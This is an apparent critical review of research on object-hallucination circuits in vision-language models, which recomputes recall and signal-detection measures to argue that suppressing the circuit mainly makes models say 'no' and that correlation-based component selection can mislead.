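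The reductions in Llama and InternVL3-8B are too large to be due to chance. But the percentages for these two models don't fit a test of 400 questions, because 84.6% of 400 would be 338.4 correct answers. They do fit 500 questions, half of them about absent objects. The results for these models therefore seem to include the 100 questions used to choose s.

Liu and colleagues compared this intervention with three others. The random control applies the same scaling to the same number of randomly chosen sublayers, averaged over five draws. The other two assume that a single direction in a component's activity separates hallucinated from correct answers. Mean-difference projection takes the line between the two group averages and alters the activity only along it. Inference-time intervention (ITI), an existing method for making language models more truthful, trains a linear classifier on each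 attention head and shifts the activity of the best heads along the classifier's direction. The table shows the change in the hallucination rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Random sublayers | Mean difference | ITI | Scaling the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Not tested | Not tested | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +7.2 | +1.0 | −7.0 | −14.0 |
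| InternVL3-8B | +0.7 | +1.5 | −11.0 | −10.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | Not tested | Not tested | −0.5 | −6.5 |

The random control rules out the possibility that weakening any group of sublayers would reduce hallucinations. However, it covers only three models, and its sublayers match the pathway's in number but not in layer or type, so the location of the sublayers could still explain part of the effect.

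ITI did worse than scaling in four models but slightly better in InternVL3-8B, although the researchers write that single-direction methods are consistently less effective. The methods also weren't compared under quite the same conditions. The researchers say that all of them act on the same hallucination components, but for ITI they describe ranking heads from every layer of the model.

They attribute the weaker results to a hallucination signal that spans several directions. For each hallucination sublayer, they measured how the activity on hallucinated questions deviates from the average on correct ones. The most important direction accounted for only 45% to 69% of this variation, so a method that changes one direction would miss the rest. But most of the variation may be unrelated to hallucination. Because photographs differ, a random selection of correctly answered questions would also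 scatter around the average in many directions. Liu and colleagues give this reason for not interpreting the same measurement in the grounding pathway. Repeating the calculation on correct answers alone would show how much of the scatter is specific to errors.

Setting the grounding pathway's output to zero instead reduced all five models to chance accuracy. The study calls this contrast a double dissociation, in which suppressing one pathway reduces hallucinations and suppressing the other destroys the ability to do the task. But it removed the grounding pathway completely and only weakened the hallucination pathway. Halving the grounding pathway's output had much less effect, changing accuracy by no more than two points in any model in a test on 100 questions. In InternVL3-14B, accuracy rose from 87% to 89% and the hallucination rate fell from 20% to 8%. That is only six fewer hallucinations,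 but the study attributes this kind of improvement to suppressing the hallucination pathway.

### Other questions and other images

Liu and colleagues then tested the same settings on questions they had not used to choose those settings. On POPE's popular split, the hallucination rate fell by 40% to 74%. On the random split, where most models rarely hallucinate to begin with, it fell by 1 to 4 points in three models and barely changed in the other two.

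A harder test is AMBER, because its photographs are different. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images from test sets and free image libraries, to avoid pictures that models had seen in training. Annotators listed what each image shows and which absent objects a model would be likely to imagine. The yes-or-no questions come in three types:

- Existence questions ask whether one of the absent objects is in the image.
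- Attribute questions ask about an object's state, such as its colour, about the number of objects, or about what a person or animal is doing.
- Relation questions ask whether there is direct contact between two objects.

These are the changes in the hallucination rate in percentage points, with the relative reduction in brackets:

| Model | Existence | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.2 (10%) | Less than 1 point | −16.5 (36%) |
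| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −3.0 (15%) | +1.5 | −2.3 (6%) |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −10.8 (42%) | −9.5 (23%) | −6.5 (47%) |
| InternVL3-8B | −3.4 (15%) | −8.6 (17%) | −15.8 (39%) |
| InternVL3-14B | Less than 1 point | −1.5 (3%) | +1.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the circuit transfers to relations but not to attributes. They suggest that relation errors, like object errors, come from language priors. For instance, a model trained on many descriptions of cups on tables might well answer that a cup is touching the table when someone is holding it just above. They suggest that attribute errors may instead come from imprecise visual features.

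The numbers support this only in part. Relation errors fell by more than a third in three models and hardly at all in the other two. Attribute errors also fell considerably in two models. In Llama, they fell by more points than relation errors did, and the relative reduction was smaller only because Llama started with about three times as many attribute errors. Only Qwen3-VL fits the conclusion well.

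The existence results are the most puzzling, because these questions are almost the same as POPE's and a circuit for object hallucination should transfer to them best. Yet in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B, the relative reduction is only 10% to 15%, far smaller than for relation questions or on POPE. AMBER's absent objects may cause errors in a different way from those POPE chooses by co-occurrence. The reduction on relation questions may also come from something other than a better understanding of the image. Liu and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer is "no" in this test, so any intervention that makes a model less likely to say "yes" would appear to transfer.

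The wording of the relation questions also limits the conclusion to one narrow kind of relation. Wang and colleagues defined a relation as direct contact, which leaves out positions such as "behind" and actions such as "riding".

### Do the five models share an organisation?

The models have different numbers of layers, so Liu and colleagues expressed each layer's position as a fraction of the total depth. They then compared whether the circuits' pathways occupy the same broad regions and, at a finer scale, whether their effects match layer by layer. They conclude that the models share an organisation but differ in their wiring.

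The first half of this conclusion rests on Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. The study applied it to all six pairs of four models, leaving out InternVL3-14B. The p-values ranged from 0.23 to 1.00, so no pair differed significantly, and the study took this as evidence of a common pattern.

A non-significant result doesn't support the claim that the two models share an organisation. The test assumes that they are alike and measures the evidence against that assumption, so with few components it can miss even a large difference. Suppose that five of the six hallucination sublayers in InternVL3-8B (83%) were in the first half of the network, compared with four of the 12 in Qwen3-VL (33%). Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.13, and by the study's standard the two models would still share an organisation.

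To show that two models are similar, a researcher has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as some chosen limit and asks whether the data rule this out. Liu and colleagues did run such a test, but only on the small scale, where they used it to argue that the models are unalike. They correlated the effect sizes along the depth of each pair of models and tested whether the correlation was smaller than 0.3 in either direction:

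| Pair | Correlation | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL and LLaVA | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 | Negligible |
| LLaVA and Llama | +0.06 | −0.15 to 0.28 | Negligible |
| Qwen3-VL and Llama | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.03 | Inconclusive |
| LLaVA and InternVL3-8B | −0.21 | −0.39 to −0.02 | Inconclusive |
| Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B | +0.24 | +0.04 to 0.42 | Inconclusive |
| InternVL3-8B and Llama | −0.33 | −0.47 to −0.18 | Moderately negative |

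So the evidence for different wiring is firm for two pairs. The table is also evidence against the shared organisation. If hallucination sublayers were mostly early and grounding sublayers mostly later in every model, effect sizes would rise with depth in all of them and the correlations would be positive, but four of the six are negative. At depths where InternVL3-8B has grounding sublayers, Llama tends to have hallucination sublayers, and vice versa.

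The clear similarity among the models is that each contains sublayers with positive d and sublayers with negative d. This isn't a strong finding, because a network with dozens of sublayers whose effects vary with the answer is likely to have some of each. The selection rule then turns these into two pathways in any model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the organisation develops during training and doesn't come from a particular architecture. One reason they give is that the two InternVL3 models, which share a design, are no more alike on the small scale than unrelated models are. But no experiment in the study varies the training while holding the design constant, or the other way round. All five models learned from large collections of images and text and contain the same kinds of layer, so a feature they share could come from either their training or their design.

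*Where Hallucinations Live* describes an experiment that does separate the two. The researchers trained two new connectors for LLaVA-1.6 while keeping the image encoder and language model fixed. One connector replaced each image vector with the nearest entry in a learned list (vector quantisation). The other was an ordinary network like the original. Both were trained for 2,000 steps on the same captions. The model with the quantising connector then answered "yes" to 85.5% of POPE questions, and ablating the attention in its first layer reduced this to 14.1%. With the ordinary connector, the ablation reduced "yes" answers from 13.7% to 8.7%.

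The two versions differed only in quantisation, so quantisation must have caused the difference. The researchers therefore attribute hallucination in models of this type to architecture and pretraining. Their result concerns an extreme yes-bias, and they did not find the same circuit in the standard LLaVA-1.6 or in Qwen2.5-VL, so it doesn't refute what Liu and colleagues propose for other designs. It does show that a change in architecture alone can create an early-layer mechanism that drives wrong answers on POPE. To test the training explanation in a comparable way, researchers could apply the five-model procedure to one model at several points during its image training and see when the two pathways appear.

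## Does suppressing the circuit remove hallucinations or make the model say "no"?

When Liu and colleagues weakened the hallucination pathway, wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, but accuracy hardly changed. The only other error possible on POPE is answering "no" when the object is present, so the model must have made more of those errors.

The study doesn't give recall for this test, but recall follows from the two figures that it does give. Half of the questions are about present objects, so

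accuracy = (recall + 1 − hallucination rate) ÷ 2

recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + hallucination rate

Liu and colleagues published all four counts for InternVL3-8B on the 100 questions they used to choose their settings, so we can check the formula against them. The unmodified model gave 47 correct "yes" answers, 3 missed objects, 10 wrong "yes" answers and 40 correct "no" answers. Its accuracy was 87% and its hallucination rate was 20%. From these, the formula gives a recall of 94%, which matches the counts (47 out of 50).

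### Missed objects replace hallucinations

In Llama-3.2-Vision, suppressing the circuit reduced the number of wrong "yes" answers from 46 to 11 on 250 questions about absent objects. However, the number of objects the model missed rose from 30 to 66 on 250 questions about present objects, lowering recall from 88.0% to 73.6%. The total number of errors went from 76 to 77.

The other models follow the same pattern. The missed objects, recall, d′ (how well the model tells present from absent objects) and c (how much it leans towards "no") in this table are calculated from the published accuracies and hallucination rates:

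| Model | Wrong "yes" | Missed objects | Recall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 46 → 11 of 250 | 30 → 66 of 250 | 88.0% → 73.6% | 2.08 → 2.34 | −0.14 → +0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21 → 10 of 250 | 38 → 54 of 250 | 84.8% → 78.4% | 2.41 → 2.54 | +0.18 → +0.48 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39 → 14 of 250 | 19 → 54 of 250 | 92.4% → 78.4% | 2.44 → 2.38 | −0.21 → +0.40 |
| InternVL3-14B | 31 → 18 of 200 | 17 → 31 of 200 | 91.5% → 84.5% | 2.39 → 2.36 | −0.18 → +0.16 |
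| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 10 → 6 of 200 | 36 → 40 of 200 | 82.0% → 80.0% | 2.56 → 2.72 | +0.36 → +0.52 |

In every model, suppressing the circuit added at least as many missed objects as it removed hallucinations. Across all five models, hallucinations fell by 88 and missed objects rose by 105. The criterion moved towards "no" in every model, by 0.16 to 0.68, while d′ rose in three models and fell slightly in two. Most of the reduction in hallucinations is therefore what we would expect if the models had simply become less likely to answer "yes".

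Llama is the best candidate for a real improvement, since its d′ rose by 0.26. A change in threshold alone would have cut its recall to about 64% at a hallucination rate of 4.4%, but its recall was 73.6%. However, with 250 questions of each kind, the standard error of the change in d′ would be about 0.21 if the two runs were independent. Both runs used the same questions, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but calculating it requires the model's answers to individual questions.

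The calculation of d′ also assumes that the evidence varies equally for present and absent objects. It may well vary more for present ones, which range from a chair that fills the photograph to a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. If the evidence had about 1.5 times as much spread for present objects, moving the threshold alone would produce the change in Llama's two rates.

When one of the strongest settings of inference-time intervention, a rival method, lowered InternVL3-8B's recall on the 100 tuning questions from 0.94 to 0.78, Liu and colleagues called the result "over-correction" towards "no". Their own intervention, scaling the hallucination pathway, lowered the same model's recall by a similar amount in the main test, from 0.92 to 0.78.

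LLaVA shows what happens as the suppression covers more of the pathway. These are the results of halving the output of its strongest hallucination sublayers, again with recall calculated from the published figures:

| Sublayers halved | Hallucination rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 80.0% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 71.5% |
| All 30 | 1.5% | 60.5% |

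Halving all 30 removes seven hallucinations and adds 43 missed objects. Halving only the three strongest makes the model answer "yes" slightly more often, the opposite of the effect expected from their label. That difference is only three extra hallucinations and six fewer missed objects, so it could be chance.

Recall should also fall on POPE's other splits, because they contain the same questions about present objects. On the random split, suppression lowered Llama's hallucination rate by only 4.0 points. If recall fell by 14.4 points there too, accuracy should have dropped by about 5 points. The same calculation gives drops of about 6 points for InternVL3-8B and 3 each for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-14B. Liu and colleagues write that the loss of accuracy stays within two points for most models, but their table for these splits lists only hallucination rates. Publishing the accuracies would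 make the derived recall easy to check.

Hallucinations can be reduced with a smaller trade-off than this. *CAST* (2026), which describes a method that uses captions to steer a model's attention to the image, reports all four counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular split. Wrong "yes" answers fell from 274 to 120 and missed objects rose from 140 to 223, each out of 1,500 questions. The model missed about one more real object for every two hallucinations it avoided. From these counts, d′ rises from 2.23 to 2.45, with a shift towards "no" of about 0.4.

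Even these counts need caution. The unmodified model missed 140 present objects on the popular split and 160 on the random split, although the questions about present objects are the same in both. This may be because the evaluation sampled answers at random, in which case some of the change would be noise.

### Which questions the results cover

The accuracies published for Llama and InternVL3-8B are possible with 500 questions but not with the 400 test questions that Liu and colleagues describe. Qwen3-VL's results have the same problem.

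The study's accuracies could come from 400 questions if they were rounded down, but its hallucination rate of 8.4% could not, because 8.4% of 200 is 16.8 wrong answers. The rate is exactly 21 wrong answers out of 250.

The extra 100 questions are probably the tuning questions. Liu and colleagues also published baseline hallucination rates for the 400 test questions and, in another experiment, for the 100 tuning questions. Adding the two reproduces the numbers in the main result for all three models:

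| Model | Wrong "yes", 200 test questions | Wrong "yes", 50 tuning questions | Sum | Main result, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 33 | 13 | 46 | 46 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29 | 10 | 39 | 39 |

The study attributes the different baselines to different evaluation pipelines, but this difference wouldn't explain why the sums match exactly. The results for LLaVA and InternVL3-14B are consistent with 400 questions.

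This mistake, if it is one, doesn't account for the whole reduction. Llama gave 11 wrong "yes" answers after suppression. Even if all 11 were on test questions, its wrong "yes" answers on those questions fell from 33 to 11, or by two thirds. Under the same worst-case assumption, they fell by about half for InternVL3-8B (29 to 14) and by a third for Qwen3-VL (15 to 10).

How Liu and colleagues chose the settings matters more, because they looked for settings that reduced hallucinations and allowed accuracy to fall by up to two points. On a balanced test, a model that leans towards "yes" can meet that condition just by raising its threshold for saying "yes", because the extra objects it misses cancel out the hallucinations it removes. Three of the five models leaned towards "yes" to begin with (a negative c), and two of these had the largest shifts.

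### Does the change of sign mean a change of function?

The other central finding is that restoring a sublayer in the grounding pathway helps when the model is right and hurts when it hallucinates. Liu and colleagues infer that a language prior has taken over these sublayers. But the effect can also change sign because they sorted the questions by the model's answer.

Suppose that a sublayer always passes on 30% of the photograph's influence, whatever that influence is. Take four photographs without a chair, and suppose that the corrupted run favours neither answer. The clean logit difference is the score of "no" minus the score of "yes":

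| Photograph | Clean logit difference | Model's answer | Effect of restoring the sublayer | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | +3.0 | "no" | +0.9 | 30% |
| Beach | +2.0 | "no" | +0.6 | 30% |
| Office | +1.0 | "no" | +0.3 | 30% |
| Laid table | −1.0 | "yes" | −0.3 | 30% |

The average effect is +0.6 for the correct answers and −0.3 for the hallucinations. The sublayer does the same thing every time, and the sign changes only because the researchers divided the questions by which answer the photograph supported.

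Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a grounding sublayer pulls the corrupted run towards the clean run's answer, which is wrong when the model hallucinates. This doesn't show that a language prior has taken over the sublayer, because a sublayer that accurately transmits the image of a coat that looks like a chair would also push towards the wrong "yes".

The published results look less like a reversal when we ask how often a grounding sublayer favours the model's own answer. For correct answers, that is the share of positive effects, and for hallucinations it is the share of negative ones:

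| Model | Effects favouring the model's answer, when correct | When hallucinating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83% | 76% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 68% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 61% | 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74% | 67% |
| InternVL3-14B | 70% | 79% |

In roughly 60% to 80% of cases, the sublayers support the answer the model is about to give, whether or not that answer is correct. They do this more often during hallucinations in three models and less often in two.

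Dividing each effect by the total effect removes the artificial change of sign. In the example with four photographs, every scaled effect is 30%, so Cohen's d (the measure used to choose sublayers) would be 0 and the sublayer wouldn't enter either pathway. Liu and colleagues chose their sublayers from scaled effects, and the strongest reached a d of +1.59, so simple transmission of the photograph's influence can't account for the whole grounding pathway. But they reported the change of sign for unscaled effects, and simple transmission alone can produce that change.

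Scaling also creates a problem of its own. Suppose that restoring a sublayer adds 30% of the total effect and, in addition, always pushes the answer 0.2 towards "yes". If the total effect is +2 on a correct answer and −1 on a hallucination, we get:

| | Correct "no" | Wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Effect of restoring the sublayer | +0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 | −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 |
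| Share of total effect | 20% | 50% |

The share is larger for the hallucination, so the rule would put this sublayer in the hallucination pathway if the difference were reliable. A sublayer that constantly pushed towards "no" would show the opposite pattern (40% and 10%), and the rule would put it in the grounding pathway. The selection could therefore separate sublayers by their bias towards "yes" or "no", and turning down the ones that always favour "yes" would make the model say "no" more often.

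This may partly explain the result for InternVL3-8B, where restoring a hallucination sublayer moved the answer slightly towards "yes" on average in both groups (−0.09 and −0.16). In the other four models, restoring one did so only when the model was right, so a constant push can't fully explain their results.

Liu and colleagues could test the alternative without running the models again. If simple transmission explains the change of sign, the scaled effects of the grounding sublayers should stay positive during hallucinations. Many of the sublayers outside the circuit, of which Qwen3-VL has 46, should also show the change of sign.

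### The random control

The random control is the best evidence against a trivial explanation. Turning down randomly chosen sublayers didn't reduce hallucinations in any of the three models tested, so general damage to the network can't explain the reduction.

However, the effect of an intervention that changes only the threshold can still depend on exactly what the researcher changes. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), for example, studies a VLM that judges whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings and none of the safer ones. Zhou found a direction in the model's activity associated with fear in unrelated photographs, and added it while the model assessed the buildings.

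Steering the model along the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged to 75.7%. Random directions of the same size had no significant effect (p = 0.46), and neither did a direction associated with happiness (p = 0.84). These controls suggest that the effect is specific to the fear direction, but they don't show that the direction helps the model recognise danger. The criterion c fell by 1.5, which means the model flagged buildings more readily, and the sensitivity d′ fell by 0.5, so it got no better at telling unsafe buildings from safer ones. The published values imply that it now also flagged about 10 of the 28 safer buildings.

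The test had only 65 buildings, and the original d′ depends on a correction that was needed because there were no false alarms. Still, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports a similar result for text models. Training four models to imitate steered versions of themselves changed their criteria with no significant change in sensitivity, and a random direction of the same size didn't have this effect.

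For the random sets, Liu and colleagues report only the change in the hallucination rate. They would need to report recall for those sets too before the control could distinguish a better-informed model from one that is more reluctant to say "yes".

### Removing the other pathway

Second, they argue that the two pathways function differently, because removing the grounding pathway reduces all five models to chance. They say this rules out a shared yes-bias.

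Reducing the grounding pathway to a quarter of its strength is a fairer comparison with the intervention on the hallucination pathway, and Liu and colleagues tried this on the 100 tuning questions. The published accuracies and hallucination rates give these counts, each out of 50:

| Model | Wrong "yes" | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 → 8 | 8 → 4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5 → 15 | 6 → 6 |
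| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 13 → 1 | 6 → 39 |
| InternVL3-8B | 10 → 25 | 3 → 0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 10 → 0 | 3 → 48 |

The LLaVA results support the claim of different functions. With the circuit suppressed, LLaVA gives ten more wrong "yes" answers without correctly identifying any more of the objects that are present, so it is worse at telling present objects from absent ones. Llama and InternVL3-14B also lose much of this ability, and they shift strongly towards answering "no".

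In InternVL3-8B, the two pathways look more like opposing influences on a single tendency to say "yes". Weakening the grounding pathway makes the model say "yes" more often, whether or not the object is present, and weakening the hallucination pathway makes it say "no" more often. Qwen3-VL shifts in the same directions, but by only a few answers. Yes-bias remains a good explanation in both models.

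The experiment shows that the pathways aren't interchangeable, and that in at least three models the grounding pathway helps distinguish present from absent objects. It doesn't show that the hallucination pathway produces false evidence of a chair, because one set of components could assess the evidence while another sets the threshold for answering "yes".

### An experiment that would decide

Pairs of photographs that differ only in whether they contain the object asked about could settle whether suppressing the circuit removes hallucinations or makes the model say "no". Moon and colleagues have already made such pairs by removing objects from POPE's photographs. Researchers would choose the sublayers using one set of photographs and the scaling factor using another, then test the result on a third.

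For each image, they would record the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", with and without suppression. An invented pair shows what to look for:

| | Chair present | Chair removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | +3.0 ("yes") | +0.8 ("yes") | 2.2 |
| Constant push towards "no" | +1.5 ("yes") | −0.7 ("no") | 2.2 |
| Better use of the image | +3.0 ("yes") | −0.7 ("no") | 3.7 |

The constant push corrects the hallucination and keeps the right answer, so the share of pairs with two correct answers, which Moon and colleagues call "true understanding", would rise in both cases. Their benchmark also counts pairs in which a model says "yes" to both images, and a higher threshold alone could correct some of those. We can distinguish the two interventions by the gap between the two scores, because a constant push leaves it unchanged. Suppression could also widen the gap by stretching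 all the scores, without improving the model's judgement, so researchers should report recall and d′ as well.

The sanity test in *Where Hallucinations Live* can detect a model that has stopped responding to the image, but not a constant push towards "no". It requires that the score difference still varies from question to question and that its average is still higher for present objects than for absent ones, and a constant push meets both conditions.

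A more informative test would lower the unmodified Llama's "yes" score by the same amount on every question until its hallucination rate is 4.4%. If its recall is then also about 74%, suppressing 20 sublayers works no better than subtracting a constant. If recall falls to 64%, the suppression improves the model's use of the evidence. The test requires only the scores that the unmodified model has already produced. With all 1,500 questions of each kind in the adversarial split, the standard error of the change in d′ would be about 0.09, small enough to detect an improvement of 0.26.

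Bendre and colleagues offer a way to test whether suppression targets hallucinations. They took all the questions to which a model said "yes" and ranked them by how far a method pushed the score towards "no". A selective method should push hallucinations further than correct answers. Visual contrastive decoding had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while an artificial correction that used information about whether the object was present reached 0.89.

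The average push in each group also matters. Self-introspective decoding, another method, reached 0.69 even though it pushed both groups towards "yes", because it pushed the hallucinations less. Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many correct answers a method changes. Llama's 36 additional missed objects are a net figure, so suppression may have made it miss more than 36 objects it had previously found, and find some it had missed before.

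Reversing the question would show whether suppression changes the model's preference for the word "yes" or "no", or changes the evidence it requires. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* separates these two effects by rewording questions so that "no" has the opposite meaning. In four of 16 text models, an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". For POPE, the reversed question could be "Is the image free of chairs?" If suppression also makes the model say "no" more often to this question, it has increased the model's preference for the word.

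Captions provide a test without a yes-or-no answer that could be biased. In one example from *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, researchers asked a model whether an image showed a normal scene. Their intervention corrected the answer from "yes" to "no", but the model's explanation described the scene as unusual both before and after the intervention.

*Where Hallucinations Live* did find that ablating the first attention layer of the model VILA-U improved captions, lowering the share of hallucinated objects from 10.3% to 7.1%. The captions were also about half as long, but cutting the original captions to the same length lowered the share only to 9.5%. The model also named fewer of the objects present, 51.6% instead of 58.5%, so even in captions some of the reduction may come from greater caution.

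## Why can choosing components by correlation mislead?

When Liu and colleagues restore one sublayer on one question, they change nothing else in the run, so any change in the logit difference is an effect of that sublayer. But they choose components by comparing the average effect on questions the model got right with the average effect on questions it got wrong. They did not control which questions fell into each group, and the wrong answers may involve different scenes, different objects or narrower margins. The comparison is therefore observational, even though each effect in it was measured experimentally.

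Correlation can mislead in the same way in medicine. A doctor might find that a drug lowers blood pressure more in patients who later have a heart attack. That wouldn't show that the drug causes heart attacks, because older patients might both respond more strongly to the drug and have more heart attacks.

### When the scene explains both

In an example from Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a kitchen, correctly mentions the refrigerator and adds an oven that isn't there. Suppose that a model makes many such errors in kitchens and few in streets. Suppose also that one sublayer transmits more of the photograph's influence in kitchens, whether or not the answer is right:

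| | Correct "no" | Wrong "yes" | Share of the total effect restored, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions about streets | 480 | 20 | 10% |
| 500 questions about kitchens | 390 | 110 | 40% |

The average share is higher for hallucinations (35%) than for correct answers (23%) only because most of the hallucinations are in kitchens. If single questions scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 25 points, Cohen's d is about −0.41. Its magnitude exceeds the cutoff of 0.3, so the sublayer would be included in the hallucination pathway, even though it behaves the same for right and wrong answers within kitchens and within streets.

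Other selection methods share this weakness. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) describes ablating each head and subtracting its average effect on other words from its average effect on hallucinated words. Yang and colleagues' contrastive influence has the same form. In their case, a word's position in the caption could be the confounder, as the kitchen was in the earlier example.

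### The largest d and the largest effect

In LLaVA, d does not seem to measure how much a sublayer contributes to hallucination, because suppressing only the few sublayers with the largest values made hallucination worse. When Liu and colleagues halved the output of the top three or five sublayers, wrong "yes" answers to 200 absent-object questions rose from 10 to 13. Halving the output of the top eight or ten reduced wrong answers to 6, and halving the top 15 reduced them to 8.

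The patching results give a reason to expect the initial rise. In LLaVA, restoring a hallucination sublayer during a hallucination moved the answer slightly towards the correct one on average, so weakening such a sublayer could easily make hallucination worse.

But these error counts are very small. Even if only three answers changed between 10 and 13 errors, all for the worse, chance would produce a result this one-sided one time in four. The published 40% reduction, from 10 errors to 6, is barely stronger evidence, because four changes in one direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The clearest contrast is between 13 errors with five sublayers and 6 with ten. If seven answers changed, all for the better, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 1 in 64. If nine improved and two got worse, it would be about 1 in 15.

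Liu and colleagues call the ten sublayers a "compact core" of the pathway. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the five highest-ranked sublayers do harm and that the next few more than offset it. If the differences are noise, the LLaVA results provide no evidence for the ranking. The choice of ten sublayers also depended on very little data, since the tuning set had 50 absent-object questions and the unmodified model got only five of them wrong.

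### Interchangeable neurons

Choosing components by correlation can mislead when many of them carry similar information, as research on text models shows. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons (the units inside an MLP sublayer) linked to hallucination. They asked six language models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a linear classifier on the neurons' contributions, with a penalty that sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons.

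In Mistral-7B, a classifier using only the selected "H-neurons", 0.035% of the total, labelled 78% of answers correctly, compared with 62% for the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the H-neurons generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. However, the comparison with random neurons applies to classification, and the amplification curves show only the H-neurons.

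The penalty makes the selection hard to interpret. If two neurons' activations almost always rise and fall together, using both improves the classifier little, so it keeps one and drops the other. Which one it keeps can depend on small chance variations in the data. The dropped neuron may be just as important to the model, or it may be the only one of the two that affects the answer.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for this in two Gemma models, using only text. Across three sets of questions, the procedure selected 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the overlap between sets (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. At 0.45, two sets of ten neurons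 would share about six. When the researchers used a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top neurons.

They also switched the selected neurons off, and did the same to random neurons from the same layers. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Unmodified | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
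| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical questions | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

On trivia, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from switching off the selected neurons. The published significance test (p < 0.001) compares switching off the selected neurons with leaving the model unmodified, so it doesn't show that they matter more than random ones. The drop is also surprising, because switching off neurons that cause hallucinations should make a model more accurate. The model may have declined to answer more often, which would lower accuracy if refusals were scored as wrong. That would fit the account of Gao and colleagues, but a single accuracy figure can't distinguish refusals from new mistakes. Cavus and colleagues also note that they didn't rule out general damage to the model.

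In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models answering medical questions. They found that selected neurons detected hallucinations better than random ones only when the classifier used fewer than about 50 neurons. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC for BioMistral-7B was 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best detector. Intervening on the selected neurons was not meaningfully more effective than intervening on random ones.

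The subject of the questions can also act as a common cause, like the kitchen. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained H-neuron classifiers in six areas, including law, finance and computer code. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.87, but their three sets of questions were all factual and much more alike than the six areas.

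None of these experiments involved images, but neighbouring sublayers in a VLM receive nearly the same residual stream, so their activity is probably correlated too. A list of 12 hallucination sublayers could therefore be one of several that fit the data about equally well.

### Selection and testing on related data

Selecting the components with the largest measured differences also overstates those differences. With 131 hallucinations and 869 correct answers, the standard error of d is about 0.09. A sublayer whose true d is 0.25 would exceed the cutoff of 0.3 about 30% of the time, and in those cases its measured d would average 0.36. The data used to select components therefore can't also give a reliable estimate of their true d.

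Fresh questions remove this exaggeration, but they don't show that a result extends to a new kind of input. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured the effect of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on two separate sets of 100 word-copying problems. The heads' rankings on the two sets agreed almost perfectly (correlation 0.974). But both sets followed the same template, so the agreement shows that the measurements contain little noise, not that the heads matter for other kinds of copying. New POPE questions about photographs already used have the same limitation.

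Tuning can create a similar problem. Gao and colleagues set the strength of their penalty partly by how well a model answered trivia questions with the H-neurons suppressed, so good trivia performance after suppression would be weak evidence that the model can do without those neurons.

### How many random controls are enough?

Kadir and Sonntag tested how much the selection method affects which heads are selected as attending to the relevant part of an image. They used two wordings of the request, two collections of images and three positions for measuring attention (the last word of the prompt, the words of the question or the generated answer). The combinations gave 12 lists of 100 heads for the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

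Two random halves of the same data gave lists with 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing the images left a median of 84 in common, changing the wording left 55, and changing where attention was measured left 49. So which heads a study identifies as a model's visual heads can depend on a choice that looks like a technical detail.

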